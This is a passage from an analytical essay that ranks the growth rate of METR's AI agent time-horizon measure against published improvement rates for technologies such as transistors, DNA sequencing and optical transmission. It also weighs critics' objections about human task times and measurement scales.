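Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used price to avoid choosing a figure of merit for each technology. Almost every product has a cost per unit, while a computer or a car has too many qualities to summarise in one number. They collected inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, from research articles, government reports and market research. To qualify, a record had to cover at least ten years without a gap, use the same unit throughout and include production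 volumes. The records run from 10 to 39 years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, extended the collection to 66 series and listed a yearly rate for each. Their rates are also exponents, with a minus sign because costs fall. Reversing the sign gives the k of performance per dollar. Percentages can't be converted by reversing the sign. For the transistor, Farmer and Lafond's rate gives a k of 0.50. At that rate, the cost of a transistor falls by 39% a year, while the number of transistors a dollar buys rises by 65%.

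They then dropped 13 series whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, petrol, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose with an exponent of 0.13. Removing technologies that did not improve or got worse raises the median k from about 0.06 for all 66 series to about 0.07 (annual factor 1.07) for the remaining 53. At a k of 0.07, performance per dollar doubles in about ten years.

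The slowest of the 53 is carbon black, a pigment and rubber filler, at 0.01 (1.01). The fastest is DNA sequencing, at 0.84 (2.32), a doubling every ten months. Next come hard disks at 0.58 (1.79), transistors at 0.50 (1.65), DRAM memory chips at 0.45 (1.57) and laser diodes at 0.36 (1.43). The sixth fastest, polyester fibre, is much slower at 0.12 (1.13).

The median is low in large part because of which data were available. Thirty-nine of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and most of the chemical data stop around 1972 because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published that year. A set with as many electronic products as chemicals would have a much higher median. The dataset is therefore better evidence of how widely improvement rates vary than of the typical rate.

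Unit cost also misses improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond treat electricity as a favourable case, because a kilowatt-hour is the same product every year, and television sets as an unfavourable one, because sets became far better while each still counted as one unit. They say that dropping every questionable series would have left little data. The rates for consumer goods are therefore probably too low.

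DNA sequencing has the fastest rate and also the least certain one. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with higher rates vary more from year to year, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 + 0.76k, where k is the rate. For DNA sequencing the standard deviation is 0.83, about as large as the rate itself, and the series covers only 13 years. If the yearly changes are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.24 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.4, which corresponds to doubling times from over two years down to about six months.

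### Time or production

A rate per year assumes that time causes improvement, or is at least a good proxy for the cause. An older rule, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, attributes improvement to production instead, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Nagy and colleagues tested six such rules by using data up to past dates to forecast later costs that were already known. Wright's law was the most accurate, followed closely by the generalised version of Moore's law.

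The two are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially as well. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, who tested forecasts on 51 products and technologies, give the relation as

k = ω × r,

where ω is the fall in the logarithm of cost per unit rise in the logarithm of cumulative production, and r is the yearly growth rate of cumulative production, also as an exponent. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with every doubling of production and production doubles every two years. Then ω is 0.32, r is 0.35 and k is 0.11 (annual factor 1.12). If production doubled only every four years, Wright's law would give half that k, while Moore's law would leave it unchanged.

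The MIT data give some support to time as a predictor of performance. Magee and colleagues found that performance rose exponentially even in domains where the number of patents, their measure of inventive effort, did not. Performance had a good fit with time in all 28 domains, but with patents in fewer than half. However, patents are an imperfect measure of effort, and the cost series seldom include a technology whose production fell. We therefore can't tell from these datasets what happens to a technology's improvement rate when its funding stops growing.

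### The same technology in two datasets

Several technologies appear in both the MIT collection and the cost series, so readers can check one against the other. The table gives k, with the annual factor in brackets.

| Technology | Triulzi and Magee | Farmer and Lafond (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.29 (1.34), base pairs per dollar | 0.84 (2.32) |
| Hard disks | 0.32 (1.38), megabits per cubic centimetre | 0.58 (1.79) |
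| Transistors and processors | 0.36 (1.44), transistors per chip | 0.50 (1.65) |
| Memory chips | 0.43 (1.54), transistors per chip | 0.45 (1.57) |
| Solar panels | 0.095 (1.10), watts per dollar | 0.10 (1.11) |
| Wind turbines | 0.092 (1.10), watts per dollar | 0.04 (1.04), Denmark only |

The two datasets give similar rates for solar panels and memory chips. For hard disks, a difference in constraint explains at least some of the gap, because one dataset measures data per unit of volume and the other measures cost. Both use the same constraint for DNA sequencing, but Triulzi and Magee's series covers 34 years with seven data points and Farmer and Lafond's covers 13 years. So the choice of period alone can change a rate by a factor of almost three, and it also affects METR's doubling times. The rough order is the same in both datasets, with electronics improving at least three times as fast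 as energy technologies.

### Records since 1400

Lienhard's collection is small but covers the longest time. He compiled five histories from engineering sources (including the accuracy of mechanical clocks from 1400 to 1920), took four from the *Guinness Book of World Records* (such as the depth of drilled wells), and took five from published articles. For each, he reports a time constant, the number of years the quality takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. The inverse of the time constant is k.

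The slowest of Lienhard's 14 rates is for the speed of land transport from 1803 to 1965, with a time constant of 48.5 years, or a k of 0.021 (annual factor 1.02). The fastest is for computers from 1945 to 1970, measured in bits divided by the time needed for one addition, with a time constant of 1.1 years, or a k of about 0.92 (2.5). The second fastest is for the number of components per printed circuit from 1959 to 1976, with a k of 0.71 (2.0). Both are faster than any of the 30 MIT domains, including electronic computation, which has a k of 0.33 (1.39). The MIT rate for electronic computation covers a later period than Lienhard's rate for computers and measures only calculations per second. The median of Lienhard's 14 rates is about 0.07 (1.07).

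Lienhard thought he had found an acceleration. Technologies that began before the 1830s roughly doubled in quality during one engineer's working life of 30 years. Those that began later improved faster the later they started, with a time constant of

T = 40 × exp(−(t₀ − 1832) / 35.8) years,

where t₀ is the year in which the technology began. By 1979, he calculated, a new device should improve by a factor of e every eight months.

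Later data do not support this. The series for optical transmission starts in 1988. For a technology that began that year, the formula gives a k of about 1.95 (a factor of 7 per year), but the measured value is 0.651. Even if the technology began ten years earlier, the formula gives 1.5. Industrial 3D printing, whose series starts in 1991, has a k of only 0.376. Lienhard fitted his curve to the ten technologies in his collection that began after 1830. The most recent of these were mostly electronics, so he probably mistook a difference between kinds of technology for a difference between periods.

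His other claim was that a technology's rate of improvement stays constant once it is established. Land transport kept improving slowly even after aircraft overtook it. Farmer and Lafond agree that long-run trends tend to be consistent, but they point to several breaks in their data and to studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

### Rates predicted from patents

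Measured curves exist for only a few dozen domains, so researchers looked for a quantity that they could count in every domain and that correlated with the improvement rate, k. Benson and Magee tested ten patent characteristics on 28 domains. The best was the average number of citations a patent receives in its first three years, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k.

Triulzi and Magee use a measure of centrality instead. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation chains that connect older patents to newer ones. They compare each patent's centrality with its values in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the citation network, then rank the result against patents from the same year. For each domain, they average the centrality of the patents that its patents cite. A high average means that the domain's inventors build on work that many other inventions also depend on.

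The regression has the form

ln k = a + b × X,

where X is the domain's average centrality, and the constants a and b come from the measured domains. Singh and colleagues used it to predict rates for all 1,757 of their domains. They had formed these by matching the US and international systems for classifying patents and finding where classes overlap, which let them cover 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015.

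For the measured domains, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and measured rates is about 0.8, so the predictions account for a little under two thirds of the variation. In Triulzi and Magee's data, nine of the 30 predictions are wrong by more than a factor of two. The predicted rate for permanent magnets is 0.179 against a measured 0.048, and for genome sequencing it is 0.124 against 0.293. *Technological Improvement Rates and Evolution of Energy-Based Therapeutics*, which applies the method to medical devices, gives the uncertainty of a prediction as about ±50% (one standard deviation).

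Most of the predicted rates are low. The mean is 19%, or k = 0.19 (an annual factor of 1.21). The median k is about 0.12 (a factor of 1.13), because a few very fast domains raise the mean. MIT News reports that over 80% of domains improve at less than 25% a year.

Sources disagree about the range of improvement rates, especially the maximum. The think tank ITIF (2020) summarised the preprint as giving rates from 1.9% for skin treatments that remove hair and wrinkles to 288.8% for network management. The preprint's own maximum is 228.8%, so ITIF's figure is probably a misprint. The version published in 2021 supersedes both figures. According to MIT News, its rates range from 2% to 216%, and the fastest-improving domain is instead systems for exchanging information over several channels.

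These percentages are also exponents, because the measured rates behind the regression are exponents. A rate of 216% means a k of 2.16, which multiplies performance by 8.7 a year and doubles it in under four months. The MIT News article gives Moore's law as 36.5% in one place and 42% in another, probably because one is an exponent and the other a compounded annual increase.

Almost no measured data exist to check the fastest predictions. In the MIT News article, Magee says that the domains predicted to improve faster than computer chips mostly consist of software and algorithms. Anuraag Singh, the lead author, says in the same article that long-run measurements of performance in software and clinical medicine have "rarely, if ever, been made". Nobody has measured a curve for the domains predicted to improve at 216% and 228.8%. Both predictions are more than three times the fastest rate in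 the data used to fit the regression. Because the regression predicts the logarithm of k, equal steps in centrality multiply k by the same factor, so a small error in centrality near the top of the range becomes a large error in the rate.

Among the 30 measured domains, the method predicts a high rate only for electronic computation, the domain closest to software. It predicts a k of 1.02, an annual factor of 2.8, but the measured k is 0.33. No other prediction is above 0.52. One case can't establish that the method overrates every domain near computing, but it gives no reason to trust the software rates. With an uncertainty of ±50%, the published maximum k could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.2, which corresponds to a doubling time between about eight months and two and a half months.

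### The datasets side by side

The table gives ranges and medians as k, with annual factors in brackets. It gives no separate range for Nagy and colleagues' series because they are nearly the same as those Farmer and Lafond analysed.

| Dataset | Size | Period | Kind of rate | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magee and colleagues | 28 domains | 1858–2012 | Measured performance | 0.031–0.651 (1.03–1.92) | 0.15 (1.16) |
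| Triulzi and Magee | 30 domains, including the 28 above | 1858–2015 | Measured performance | 0.012–0.651 (1.01–1.92) | 0.15 (1.16) |
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 technologies | 10 to 39 years each | Measured cost | – | – |
| Farmer and Lafond | 53 technologies, selected from 66 | 8 to 79 years each | Measured cost | 0.01–0.84 (1.01–2.32) | 0.07 (1.07) |
| Lienhard | 14 technologies | 1400–1976 | Measured performance | 0.021–0.92 (1.02–2.5) | 0.07 (1.07) |
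| Singh and colleagues, 2020 preprint | 1,757 domains | Patents from 1976 to 2015 | Predicted from patents | 0.019–2.288 (1.02–9.9) | About 0.12 (1.13) |
| Singh and colleagues, 2021 version, from MIT News | 1,757 domains | Patents from 1976 to 2015 | Predicted from patents | 0.02–2.16 (1.02–8.7) | Over 80% of domains below 0.25 (1.28) |

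## The view that the rate can be ranked, and where it falls

None of these datasets includes AI agents, and no published study appears to have ranked the time-horizon rate against the rates in them. The ranking below is therefore calculated from published rates. It is clear for technologies whose progress researchers have measured, and less certain for those whose rates Singh and colleagues predicted from patents.

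### Why a growth rate can join the list

The argument for ranking starts from the definition of a growth rate. Between two dates,

k = ln(Q₂ / Q₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

Q₁ and Q₂ have the same unit, which cancels in the ratio Q₂ / Q₁, so k is expressed per year whatever Q measures. The k for time horizons therefore has the same unit as the k for batteries or electric motors.

The compiled lists already rank technologies measured in different units. Triulzi and Magee's 30 domains use units such as kilobits per second, bushels per acre and watts per kilogram. Hybrid corn can be ranked below wireless transmission, even though bushels can't be converted into kilobits, because the ranking compares only how fast each measure grows. Many of the figures of merit also include dollars. Watts per dollar, for example, depends on wages and prices, which are human quantities just as METR's working hours are.

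Both kinds of data also form nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in the New York Times article that The Indian Express republished that METR had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

METR's series covers few years, which can bias a ranking, but it covers many doublings. The horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 and o3. At its fitted rate, optical transmission doubled about 13 times over its 14 years of data. Electric motors doubled only five times in 112 years, and batteries 3.4 times in 34 years. A dozen doublings test an exponential fit better than three do, because many curves look much the same over a small rise. By this standard, the evidence for exponential growth is better for time horizons than for batteries.

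A ranking also needs only the growth rate from METR's result, and Kwa and colleagues write that they are "more confident in the slope of the time horizon trend" than in any one model's horizon. Models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so errors in the task suite move all the horizons together. They argue that their broad forecast would hold even if the horizons were off by a factor of ten. An error that large is about 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, it would shift the forecast dates by a little under two years and leave k unchanged.

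This confidence doesn't cover the choice of tasks and years. METR (2026) describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition", so the ranking has to use several doubling times, from 89 to 207 days.

### Against measured technologies

The time horizon ranks first among the MIT domains even at the slowest of METR's headline rates. Doubling every seven months gives a k of 1.19 (an annual factor of 3.3). The fastest of the 30 measured domains, optical information transmission, has a k of 0.651 (an annual factor of 1.92), a little over half as high. If both kept their pace for ten years, optical transmission would improve about 670-fold and the time horizon would grow about 145,000-fold.

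The time horizon would tie with optical transmission if it doubled every 389 days. The upper end of Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the long-run trend is 240 days, so the time horizon improves faster than optical transmission throughout that interval.

Errors in the human times would have to be very large to change the ranking. For k to fall from 1.19 to 0.651, the true task lengths would have to span only 55% of METR's range on a logarithmic scale. METR's eight-hour tasks take 120 times as long as its four-minute tasks, but they would then take only 14 times as long. Timing errors are unlikely to be that large. The changes of under 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would move k only to between about 1.08 and 1.32.

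The time horizon also grows faster than the fastest-improving technologies in the other two collections, which are early computers in Lienhard's (0.92) and DNA sequencing in Farmer and Lafond's (0.84). It may not be growing faster than sequencing, though, because the 95% interval for sequencing extends to about 1.4, which is above the rate implied by METR's seven-month doubling time.

A greater weakness of this first-place ranking is that AI agents are software and none of the 30 MIT domains is. The ranking means AI agents are improving faster than optical fibres, chips, scanners and motors, but they may not be improving faster than other software.

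### Against Moore's law

METR and the New York Times both compared the time horizon with the computer chip, but neither compared how fast the two improve. METR's phrase "Moore's Law for AI agents" referred to the horizon's fairly steady doubling over six years. The Times drew a historical parallel, setting METR's chart beside Moore's and the charts of internet growth that the stock analyst Mary Meeker presented in the early 2000s, and asked what it would mean if METR's curve also kept climbing.

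AI agents' time horizon is growing much faster than processors are improving. The MIT researchers measured a k of 0.363 for processors. The time horizon grows 3.3 times as fast as that if it doubles every seven months, 5.3 times as fast at METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, and almost eight times as fast at its 89-day doubling time for models since 2024. At the processor rate, the 11.7 doublings between GPT-2 and o3 would take about 22 years.

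Moore's law has a much longer record. Moore predicted yearly doubling in 1965 and lengthened the period to two years in 1975, and the slower rate lasted. A ranking based on the first decade would have given chips a k of about 0.69, nearly twice the rate the MIT researchers found for 1972 to 2006. METR's series was six to seven years long in 2025, shorter than Moore's was when he revised his law.

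### Against rates predicted from patents

Singh and colleagues' 1,757 domains include software, the technology closest to AI agents. Most of the domains have predicted rates below 25% a year. A seven-month doubling time gives a k of 1.19, or 119% a year, which is almost five times 25%. This puts the time horizon in the small group of very fast domains under any interpretation.

Its place within that group depends on whether the percentages are exponents or compounded rises. The highest rate in the published version, 216%, is a k of 2.16 if it is an exponent, but would be only 1.15 if it were a compounded rise. The table compares METR's doubling times with the rates under both readings.

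| Doubling time | k | Relative to 216% as an exponent (k = 2.16) | Relative to 216% compounded (k = 1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 | 0.55 times | 1.03 times |
| 131 days | 1.94 | 0.90 times | 1.7 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.31 | 1.07 times | 2.0 times |
| 89 days | 2.86 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |

If the predicted percentages are compounded rates, all of METR's figures exceed the predicted rate for every domain, though the seven-month figure exceeds the highest by only 3%. If the percentages are exponents, the seven-month trend is about half the highest predicted rate, the 131-day trend is just below it, and only the two fastest figures are above it. The exponent reading has much better support, because the measured rates behind the predictions are exponents.

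The preprint's slightly higher maximum of 228.8% makes little difference. ITIF's summary gives 288.8%, which is probably a misprint but would matter more. Used as an exponent, that rate multiplies performance by about 18 a year, faster than even the 89-day doubling time, compared with 3.9 if it is compounded annually.

The predicted rates could be too high or too low. They also vary less than the true rates, because a regression leaves out the scatter around its line. If the 1,757 domains scatter as widely as the measured ones, some improve much faster than predicted, and a few could be faster than the fastest prediction. The time horizon would then rank lower than it does in the table.

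However, the patent method may overstate rates for software, because it predicted about three times the measured rate for electronic computation, the only measured domain close to software. If it overstated the fastest software domains by the same factor, their k would be about 0.7, and even the seven-month trend would be faster than all of them. Because this evidence comes from a single domain, the patent data support ranking the task-horizon rate near the top but don't show whether it is first.

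### The fall in the cost of genome sequencing

Part of the task horizon's lead over other technologies may come from the shorter period measured. Averages over decades smooth out bursts, and METR's fastest figures cover less than two years. A fairer comparison would be with another technology's fastest few years, such as the fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome after 2007.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) publishes what sequencing costs at the centres it funds. A genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007, so genomes per dollar grew with a k of 0.43 (an annual factor of 1.53). Around the start of 2008 the centres replaced their older machines with ones that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The cost fell to about $70,000 by October 2009, $31,000 by July 2010 and $5,100 by October 2013.

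| Length of period | Genomes per dollar, from October 2007 | k (annual factor) | AI time horizon over a similar period | k (annual factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 years | 102-fold by October 2009 | 2.31 (10.1) | Models since 2024, TH1.1 | 2.86 (17.4) |
| Under 3 years | 230-fold by July 2010 | 1.98 (7.2) | Models since 2023, TH1.1 | 1.94 (6.9) |
| About 6 years | 1,400-fold by October 2013 | 1.21 (3.3) | Models from 2019 to early 2025, TH1 | 1.22 (3.4) |

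Sequencing improved about as fast as the time horizon over both of the longer periods. Over two years, the time horizon improved faster by METR's 89-day doubling time, but sequencing's doubling time was the same as the 3.6 months reported for TH2, Kinniment and colleagues' suite. Sequencing, a well-documented technology, has therefore kept up METR's long-run pace for six years.

Starting in October 2007 makes sequencing's rate look higher, because the steepest drop came just afterward. Moving the two-year window three months later lowers k from 2.31 to 2.09 (annual factor 8.1). The choice of start date similarly raises the fastest figures for the horizon, which begin in 2023 or 2024, when growth had already picked up.

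The fall in sequencing costs then slowed sharply. NHGRI put the cost of a genome at about $525 in May 2022, which gives a k of about 0.27 (1.30) from October 2013. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, slower than before the burst. Over the whole record since 2001, k is 0.59 (1.80), below the k for optical transmission. The new machines brought one large gain, and once the centres had adopted them, the cost fell at a roughly ordinary pace for an information technology. If the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 also came from a single change of method, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it could fade in the same way.

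### The ladder of rates

The table ranks the main rates. The AI and burst rows cover short periods, while most of the measured technologies have data for 14 years or more.

| Rate | Kind | k | Annual factor | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon, models since 2024 (TH1.1) | Measured | 2.86 | 17.4 | 89 days | METR |
| AI time horizon, TH2, period not stated | Measured | 2.31 | 10.1 | 3.6 months | Faisal |
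| Genomes per dollar, 2007–2009 | Measured burst | 2.31 | 10.1 | 3.6 months | NHGRI |
| Network management, fastest in the preprint | Predicted | 2.29 | 9.9 | 3.6 months | Singh and colleagues |
| Information exchange, fastest in the published version | Predicted | 2.16 | 8.7 | 3.9 months | MIT News |
| AI time horizon, models since 2023 (TH1.1) | Measured | 1.94 | 6.9 | 131 days | METR |
| AI time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 (TH1) | Measured | 1.22 | 3.4 | 207 days | Kwa and colleagues |
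| Genomes per dollar, 2007–2013 | Measured burst | 1.21 | 3.3 | 6.9 months | NHGRI |
| Computers, 1945–1970 | Measured | 0.92 | 2.5 | 9 months | Lienhard |
| DNA sequencing cost, 13 years | Measured | 0.84 | 2.3 | 10 months | Farmer and Lafond |
| Optical information transmission | Measured | 0.65 | 1.9 | 13 months | Triulzi and Magee |
| Genomes per dollar, 2001–2022 | Measured | 0.59 | 1.8 | 14 months | NHGRI |
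| Processors (Moore's law) | Measured | 0.36 | 1.4 | 1.9 years | Triulzi and Magee |
| Median of the 30 MIT domains | Measured | 0.15 | 1.2 | 4.7 years | Triulzi and Magee |
| Batteries | Measured | 0.07 | 1.1 | 9.9 years | Triulzi and Magee |

For six years, the time horizon has grown faster than the average rate of any technology in the three measured collections, and about as fast as genome sequencing improved during its best six years. This ranking is no reason to call a seven-month doubling time impossible, but it includes no example of such a pace lasting for decades.

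Nor does a higher rung mean that one technology will displace another. Singh told MIT News that "technologies that improve faster win the market", but this requires the technologies to compete at the same job. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, show what else a forecaster needs. They compare music sent over the internet with CDs sent by post, and measure both in albums delivered per dollar. At $25 a month for 5 megabits per second, a dollar buys enough capacity to send about 227 uncompressed one-hour albums, and the postal figure is the number of discs that a dollar of postage will carry. Since both have the same unit, the date at which one overtakes the other follows from their levels and their rates:

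years until crossover = ln(Q_old / Q_new) / (k_new − k_old).

If an older technology is 100 times better today and improves at k = 0.05, while a newer one improves at k = 0.65, the newer one catches up in 7.7 years. The time horizon has no such crossover date with batteries or optical fibres, because their levels have no common unit. Somebody could calculate a crossover between agents and human workers, but only by measuring both in the same terms, such as finished tasks per dollar.

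The ranking also treats every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian find that for tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, human time is a weak guide to difficulty for AI, and conclude that jumps in that range should be interpreted differently from jumps elsewhere. Under TH1.1, 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 took place below 30 minutes, so nearly half of the growth behind the 131-day figure comes from a range where a doubling may have been unusually easy to achieve.

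## The view that human task time cannot be ranked with physical measures

Nguyen and Fithian point out that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, the number of transistors on a chip. METR's chart instead plots a statistical estimate, which other researchers can criticise and improve. Nguyen and Fithian try to improve the estimate and do not dispute the exponential growth. Other critics say that the chart's vertical axis measures nothing that could have a growth rate. If these critics are right, the time horizon cannot be ranked among technology improvement rates.

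### Which tasks and whose time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, reject the use of human time as an axis on METR's chart. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), they praise the care that went into METR's programming problems but call human time an arbitrary measure of how hard a problem is. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time to answer a question depends on the reasoning involved, the person's knowledge and the tools at hand. Marcus and Davis suspect that somebody could assemble two sets of such tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 solving half of each. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years.

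The two imagined task sets would give GPT-4 horizons that differ by a factor of 40, which is 5.3 doublings, or about three years of progress at METR's long-run pace. If the example is right, a horizon depends on both the model and the set of tasks. METR accepts this and says horizons in different fields of work differ by orders of magnitude. But a constant ratio between horizons doesn't affect k. To challenge k, Marcus and Davis would have to show that the ratio changes as models improve, and they offer no evidence of that.

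Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts difficulty for AI well across METR's suite as a whole, though not in every part of it. This is evidence against the doubt that human time could track difficulty at all. Nobody has shown the same for songwriting, so the measured growth rate of task horizons applies only to software tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to how METR carried out the idea. He says the tasks are unlike real work because software can score all of them automatically, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves other agents. He also checked 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in TH1 against METR's records. Eleven have solutions on the public internet, so models may have seen them in training, and another ten contain only public tasks.

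Witkin mainly objects to how the tasks were timed. METR recruited the 140 engineers who timed HCAST mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and it got about three successful timings per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for success and another for being the fastest. Only one person per task could win the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most had a financial reason to work slowly. They also knew less about the work than specialists would, and on METR's own code the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

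METR's defenders answer that such errors shift all the horizons together and do not change the slope. Witkin replies that the errors probably differ between tasks. A very short task takes about the same time whoever does it, but a specialist may finish a long one in a fraction of the time. Using specialists' times would therefore compress the range of task lengths and make the doubling time longer.

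He doesn't estimate how much longer, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose specialists are no faster on tasks as short as the earliest horizon in a trend and 5 or 18 times faster on tasks as long as the latest one, with the advantage growing evenly in between. The long-run trend covers 11.7 doublings from GPT-2 to o3, and an 18-fold advantage removes 4.2 of them. The trend since 2023 covers 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so the same advantage removes almost two thirds of them. The table gives k, with the annual factor in brackets.

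| Trend | As published | Specialists 5 times faster on the longest tasks | Specialists 18 times faster on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019 to early 2025 | 1.22 (3.4) | 0.98 (2.7) | 0.78 (2.2) |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 1.94 (6.9) | 1.25 (3.5) | 0.70 (2.0) |

METR argues that even errors that grow with task length would hardly affect the doubling time, because the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. The argument is stronger for the long-run trend than for the recent one, which covers a factor of only about 90. In the worst case, the time horizon improves barely faster than optical transmission, at 0.65, and more slowly than DNA sequencing and early computers.

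However, Witkin also quotes METR's finding, from recordings of 50 attempts, that people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Removing that overhead would shorten the short tasks most, which would stretch the range of task times and raise k. Witkin's objections make the error on k much wider than METR's published intervals and could move the time horizon out of first place, but they don't show that it has no improvement rate.

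### What a growth rate requires of a scale

Another objection concerns the kind of scale that human time provides, and it would stand even if METR timed a thousand specialists on every task. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, as finishing places in a race do. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale, but its zero is a convention, so ratios of Celsius temperatures mean nothing. A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number in Celsius but raises it by 36% in Fahrenheit and 3.5% in kelvin. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, has a true zero. Because k is calculated from a ratio, it is defined only for quantities on a ratio scale.

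Human time is on a ratio scale, since a two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task whatever the unit. If the time horizon is read as a record of how long people take, it therefore has a valid k, and the argument for ranking it holds.

Most people, however, read METR's chart as a record of AI capability, with human time standing in for a task's difficulty for an AI. Human time is at most a reliable guide to the order of difficulty, with longer tasks generally harder. The square root and the logarithm of human time give the same order. If difficulty is proportional to the square root, k is half as large. If it is proportional to the logarithm, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of difficulty, and k depends on where zero difficulty is set.

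Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, distinguishes the step from a measurement to the thing measured from the step from that thing to what people care about. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, and "fast" means little more than having a short sprint time. Speed also helps footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Lewis suggests that time horizons may relate to economic usefulness as sprint times relate to a footballer's transfer price.

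He also points out an odd consequence of treating the horizon as proportional to capability. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes, so the 426-minute gain between these consecutive versions would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Anything that more than doubles has this property, including the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers have no trouble ranking transistor counts because they compare ratios. Lewis's example does, however, rule out describing the ranking as one of AI *capability*.

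Physical figures of merit have the same weakness when people read them as measures of difficulty. Lienhard had to choose between two measures of low temperature whose rates of improvement differ fivefold, and the thermometer readings didn't settle which to use. Watt-hours per kilogram also don't measure how hard it is to improve a battery. Researchers of technical change include that measure in their rankings because buyers want more energy for the same weight.

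*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) argues that most test scores have no natural units, so nobody should read meaning into their slopes or turning points. Vaintrob objects less to time horizons, which she counts among the measures that directly estimate something in the real world. She discloses that she is a friend of one of the researchers behind them.

### From human time to difficulty

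Nguyen and Fithian tested how well human time stands in for difficulty. They took METR's TH1.1 results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and treated them like exam papers. Item-response theory, the branch of statistics that test designers use for exams, estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together, from who answered what correctly. Their fuller model is

log-odds of success = α − β × θ, with θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect.

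Here α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and t is its human time. The constant β is the same for all AIs. The two effects let tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR uses a straight line for f. Nguyen and Fithian use a monotone spline, a smooth curve that never falls, and fit one curve for all 26 AIs. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, which predicted no better than straight lines.

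The model also accounts for the similarity of an AI's repeated runs on the same task. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted straight-line curves, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. They actually do so in 83%, so eight runs on one task provide much less information than eight runs on different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the fits by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their model had a better average score than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures, and so did a simpler version without the family and task effects. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the curve almost coincide.

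The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute task, although they are 3.9 doublings apart on METR's scale. On tasks of any length, an AI with a 15-minute horizon has only a slightly better chance of success than one with a 4-minute horizon. A tenfold gain in horizon below 30 minutes is therefore a smaller improvement than one above it.

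Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into time. After rescaling, the abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the time horizons from their own model do. METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch, so its published minutes rise evenly with ability even where true task lengths would jump. Each doubling of the published horizon therefore represents about the same gain in ability, which eases the worry that the doublings below 30 minutes were unusually easy. But the published numbers then aren't strictly times, and a scale with equal steps of ability has no natural zero, and so no k. Doublings of true human time, which does have a k, aren't equal steps of ability.

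A ranking does not need equal percentage gains to be equally hard to achieve, and nobody requires that of battery energy. The flat stretch widens the error on k, especially for trends that start in 2023, when the best models were inside it. Tasks longer than the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers are a greater risk. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the curve to stay straight there, and a straight-line fit would not reveal a bend.

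They also assume that one number can describe an AI's ability and another a task's difficulty, that the tasks represent real work, and that METR measured human time well. Marcus, Davis and Witkin dispute the last two assumptions, and Nguyen and Fithian's paper does not address their objections.

### The same progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a measure without human time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one score per model. The formula is similar to Nguyen and Fithian's:

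expected score = σ(s × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The data determine only the relative sizes of the differences in C, so Epoch has to fix two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis notes that an earlier version put GPT-5 at 2.7.

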